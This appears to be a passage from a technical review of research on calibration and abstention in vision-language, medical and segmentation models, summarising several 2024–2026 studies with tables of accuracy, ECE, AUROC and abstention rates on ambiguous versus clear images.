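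|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, altered images and questions | 38.0 / 59.7 | 36.6 / 49.1 |
| TDIUC, questions about absent objects | 93.2 / 99.2 | 47.4 / 98.7 |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 85.6 / 85.8 | 86.1 / 88.1 |
| AMBER, objects, attributes and relations | 86.8 / 85.9 | 84.6 / 86.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations (lower is better) | 42 / 39 | 51 / 45 |
| VizWiz, photographs by blind people | 65.6 / 67.4 | 51.9 / 54.4 |
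| VQAv2, ordinary questions | 77.3 / 77.3 | 76.9 / 77.4 |

The TDIUC questions are all unanswerable, so a model could get the near-perfect scores there by refusing everything. The VQAv2 results make that unlikely, because a model that refused too often would have lost accuracy on the ordinary questions in that benchmark. Including ordinary instructions in the training did matter, since LLaVA scored only 50.0 on VQAv2 when trained on CertainlyUncertain alone. Excessive refusal may have contributed to that low score, but so may the lack of training on ordinary instructions.

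VizWiz comes closest to testing the models on naturally unanswerable questions about photographs. The two models improved by only 1.8 and 2.5 points on it, compared with 21.7 and 12.5 on UNK-VQA, which contains many altered images and questions. The VizWiz score also combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so it does not show how much better the models became at recognising the unanswerable ones.

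### Rewarding perception and judgement separately

*HumblePRM* uses reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the VLM's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Scoring usually covers only the final reply. Suppose a VLM correctly describes some capsules as unlabelled, then assumes they are vitamins and explains how to take them. A low score for the reply doesn't show whether the VLM misread the picture or drew too confident a conclusion from it.

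HumblePRM therefore has the VLM write a description, then a judgement of whether the description is enough to act on, then a reply, and scores each part separately. The paper calls the judgement "calibration", although it involves no numerical confidence.

The researchers trained the scoring model on 3,000 responses written by other language models. Half the responses were about ambiguous images, and half of all 3,000 had either the description or the judgement deliberately corrupted. For comparison, the researchers trained another scoring model on the same responses, but with labels only for the final reply.

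They tested the VLMs on 1,200 questions about clear situations and 931 about ambiguous images. In the main test, a response to an ambiguous image counted as correct only if the model declined because the picture was unclear. A confident refusal counted as wrong. A separate analysis compared how often the models abstained on ambiguous images and on clear, safe ones:

| VLM and scoring | Clear, correct (%) | Ambiguous, correct (%) | Ambiguous, abstained (%) | Clear and safe, abstained (%) |
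|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, untrained | 47.4 | 48.7 | 21.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, reply scored | 54.7 | 48.3 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen, each part scored | 54.1 | 61.6 | 91.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | 60.1 | 59.0 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, reply scored | 62.6 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemma, each part scored | 63.2 | 63.6 | 38.8 | 1.8 |

Scoring each part instead of only the reply made Qwen abstain more often on ambiguous images and less than half as often on clear, safe ones. With Gemma, abstention rose slightly on clear images and much more on ambiguous ones.

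The exact rates are unreliable. GPT-5.4 judged the responses in both analyses, but with different instructions. Under one set, the untrained Gemma recognised the ambiguity in 59% of cases, and under the other, in 12%. Scoring each part gave the best results on ambiguous images in both analyses, but scoring only the reply helped in one and not in the other.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the three models that selected the ambiguous test images, and no human checked the labels or the judgements. The researchers tested only one training run per method, so Gemma's gain of 4.6 points in the main test could be partly due to chance.

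The ambiguous test images were designed for another purpose and came from Stable Diffusion, a different generator from the three used for training. The results therefore show some transfer from one kind of synthetic image to another, but do not include a test on ambiguous real photographs.

### Training medical models with and without the image

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs to state a confidence that depends on the medical image. They made four versions of each multiple-choice question by pairing either the original image or a black one with either the original answer options or an altered set. The altered set kept the correct option but changed the wrong options and the order.

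The models often described findings in the black images as if they could see them, and sometimes chose the right answer from the wording alone. Senoglu and colleagues therefore did not assume that accuracy without the image would be zero. They sampled ten answers to each version and used the share of correct ones, $a$, as the target for the model's confidence, $c$. They also added a penalty for each pair of versions $j$ and $k$ that differ only in the image or only in the options:

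$$\bigl[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\bigr]^2$$

For example, suppose accuracy falls from 0.9 with the image to 0.3 without it, but confidence falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. The penalty is (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.25, and it would be zero only if confidence also fell by 0.6.

They trained the models on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested them on unaltered images from that collection and two others. These models always answer, so the equivalent of refusing too often would be lowering confidence on every question:

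| Model and test | Accuracy after training (%) | ECE before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, OmniMedVQA | 81 | 0.146 / 0.184 | 0.63 / 0.93 |
| MedGemma 4B, PMC-VQA | 46 | 0.445 / 0.097 | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| MedGemma 4B, MedXpertQA | 23 | 0.656 / 0.184 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniMedVQA | 66 | 0.381 / 0.136 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 49 | 0.504 / 0.058 | 0.52 / 0.70 |
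| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA | 19 | 0.790 / 0.314 | 0.50 / 0.49 |

On OmniMedVQA, both models' confidence scores became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though MedGemma's ECE got slightly worse. On MedXpertQA, the hardest test, ECE fell sharply but AUROC stayed at chance, because the models had only become less confident overall.

Another part of the training pulled every confidence towards 0.5 to stop the models from giving extreme values. For MedGemma, this pull had four times the weight of the accuracy target. Without the other penalties, an answer with a 90% chance of being right would get a confidence of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The pull probably explains why MedGemma became underconfident on OmniMedVQA, where its confidence averaged about 0.64 and its accuracy was 81%. It also improves calibration almost automatically on PMC-VQA, where accuracy was close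 to 50%.

Results are similar on the Brier score, which here is the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If MedGemma had given its average accuracy on each test as its confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.25 on PMC-VQA and 0.18 on MedXpertQA. The trained model scored 0.24 on PMC-VQA, hardly better than this constant, and 0.26 on MedXpertQA, which is worse. But choosing the constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, whereas the trained model lowered its confidence on harder tests without being told how hard they were.

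Comparing the versions of a question improved the models' judgement. Without the penalty on pairs, MedGemma's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.74 on OmniMedVQA and from 0.64 to 0.56 on PMC-VQA. The gain also depended on the test questions being similar to the training questions. When Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA, its AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on OmniMedVQA itself.

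A black image is easy to recognise, so a model could learn to lower its confidence only when the whole picture is missing. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) describes a stricter check, which replaces a medical image with another real one for which the same question has a different answer, then measures whether the model's confidence in the original answer falls. A score of 0.5 means confidence does not respond in either direction, and 1 means it always falls. Because both images are real, the model cannot rely on traces of editing.

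### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A study of text-only models suggests why such training may work best on familiar questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would assign to the correct option. On topics held out of training, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.73 on average. Before training, the correlation for the models' stated confidence was 0.04.

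The trained models were partly predicting something else, however. Yax and colleagues also measured the consistency of a model's answers, which depends on the entropy $H(p)$ of its probabilities over the $M$ options:

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

A model that gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01, so a confidence based on consistency would be far too high.

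The models' confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its confidence on similar questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely on science and medical questions.

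None of these questions included images. If VLMs behave the same way, training on synthetic images could teach them to recognise uncertainty when their answers vary, but not when they consistently misread an image. Huy and colleagues found VLMs that did the latter, repeating the same wrong answer about an ambiguous object.

### Comparing models on generated and real scenes

Researchers can also use generated images to predict which models will do best in real conditions that are hard to photograph. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested this in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) with 40 segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. All were trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs.

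The researchers generated street scenes with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "snow" or "night" and the layouts of Cityscapes photographs. Each layout specifies what every pixel should show, so it supplies the correct labels. They then compared the models' accuracy on these scenes with their accuracy on real photographs taken in the same conditions.

The table shows how well two kinds of test predicted accuracy on the real photographs, as correlations across the 40 models. The last column shows how many of the models had a lower ECE on the real photographs after temperature scaling on the generated ones:

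| Real condition | Correlation, ordinary Cityscapes photographs | Correlation, generated scenes | Models with lower ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 72.5 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 92.5 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 100 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 95 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 90 |

Generated scenes were much more useful than ordinary photographs when the conditions differed most from the training data. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. A larger version of Stable Diffusion raised the correlation to 0.93 for India and 0.89 for fog, so better generators may help further.

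A high correlation means that the models rank in roughly the same order on both sets of scenes, but their scores can still differ. In fog, most models scored between about 0.4 and 0.5 on the generated scenes and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the real ones. The generated scenes could therefore help someone choose a model, but not predict its accuracy on real ones. Temperature scaling was also less effective when fitted on generated scenes than on real photographs from the same conditions.

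Loiseau and colleagues also used in-filling to add unfamiliar objects to street photographs and measured how well each model's uncertainty identified those objects. The models' AUROCs on these pictures correlated at 0.63 with their AUROCs on real photographs of unusual objects. The correlation rose to 0.84 when the researchers used only the 656 most realistic of the 23,040 pictures.

As a control, they added cars, which the models could already recognize. The models responded to the added cars much as they did to real ones, so the in-filling did not cause most of the uncertainty. Chandu and colleagues similarly reported that removing irrelevant objects made little difference.

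Realism mattered less for training. Loiseau and colleagues raised one detection method's AUROC on the real photographs from 95.6% to about 97.3% by training it on the in-filled pictures. The full set worked as well as the hand-picked one.

These correlations concern accuracy and the detection of strange objects. Rankings by calibration error may be less stable, even between sets of real images. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of calibrating CLIP-type models on eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue. It ranked the methods by ECE on one dataset, then on another of the same type.

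The two rankings were almost unrelated on average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.06 over 30 comparisons, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. None of the 30 correlations was both positive and statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that some methods are nearly tied. With one model, for example, two methods had average ECEs of 4.44% and 4.45% on eye photographs, so a tiny change could reverse their order.

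The errors also grew. The first of those two methods had an average ECE of 33.7% on other collections of eye photographs, where the model's accuracy fell from 69% to 33%. Tu and colleagues had found that a temperature fitted to one set of everyday images usually worked on another, but calibration carried over much less well between these medical collections, even though all their images were real.
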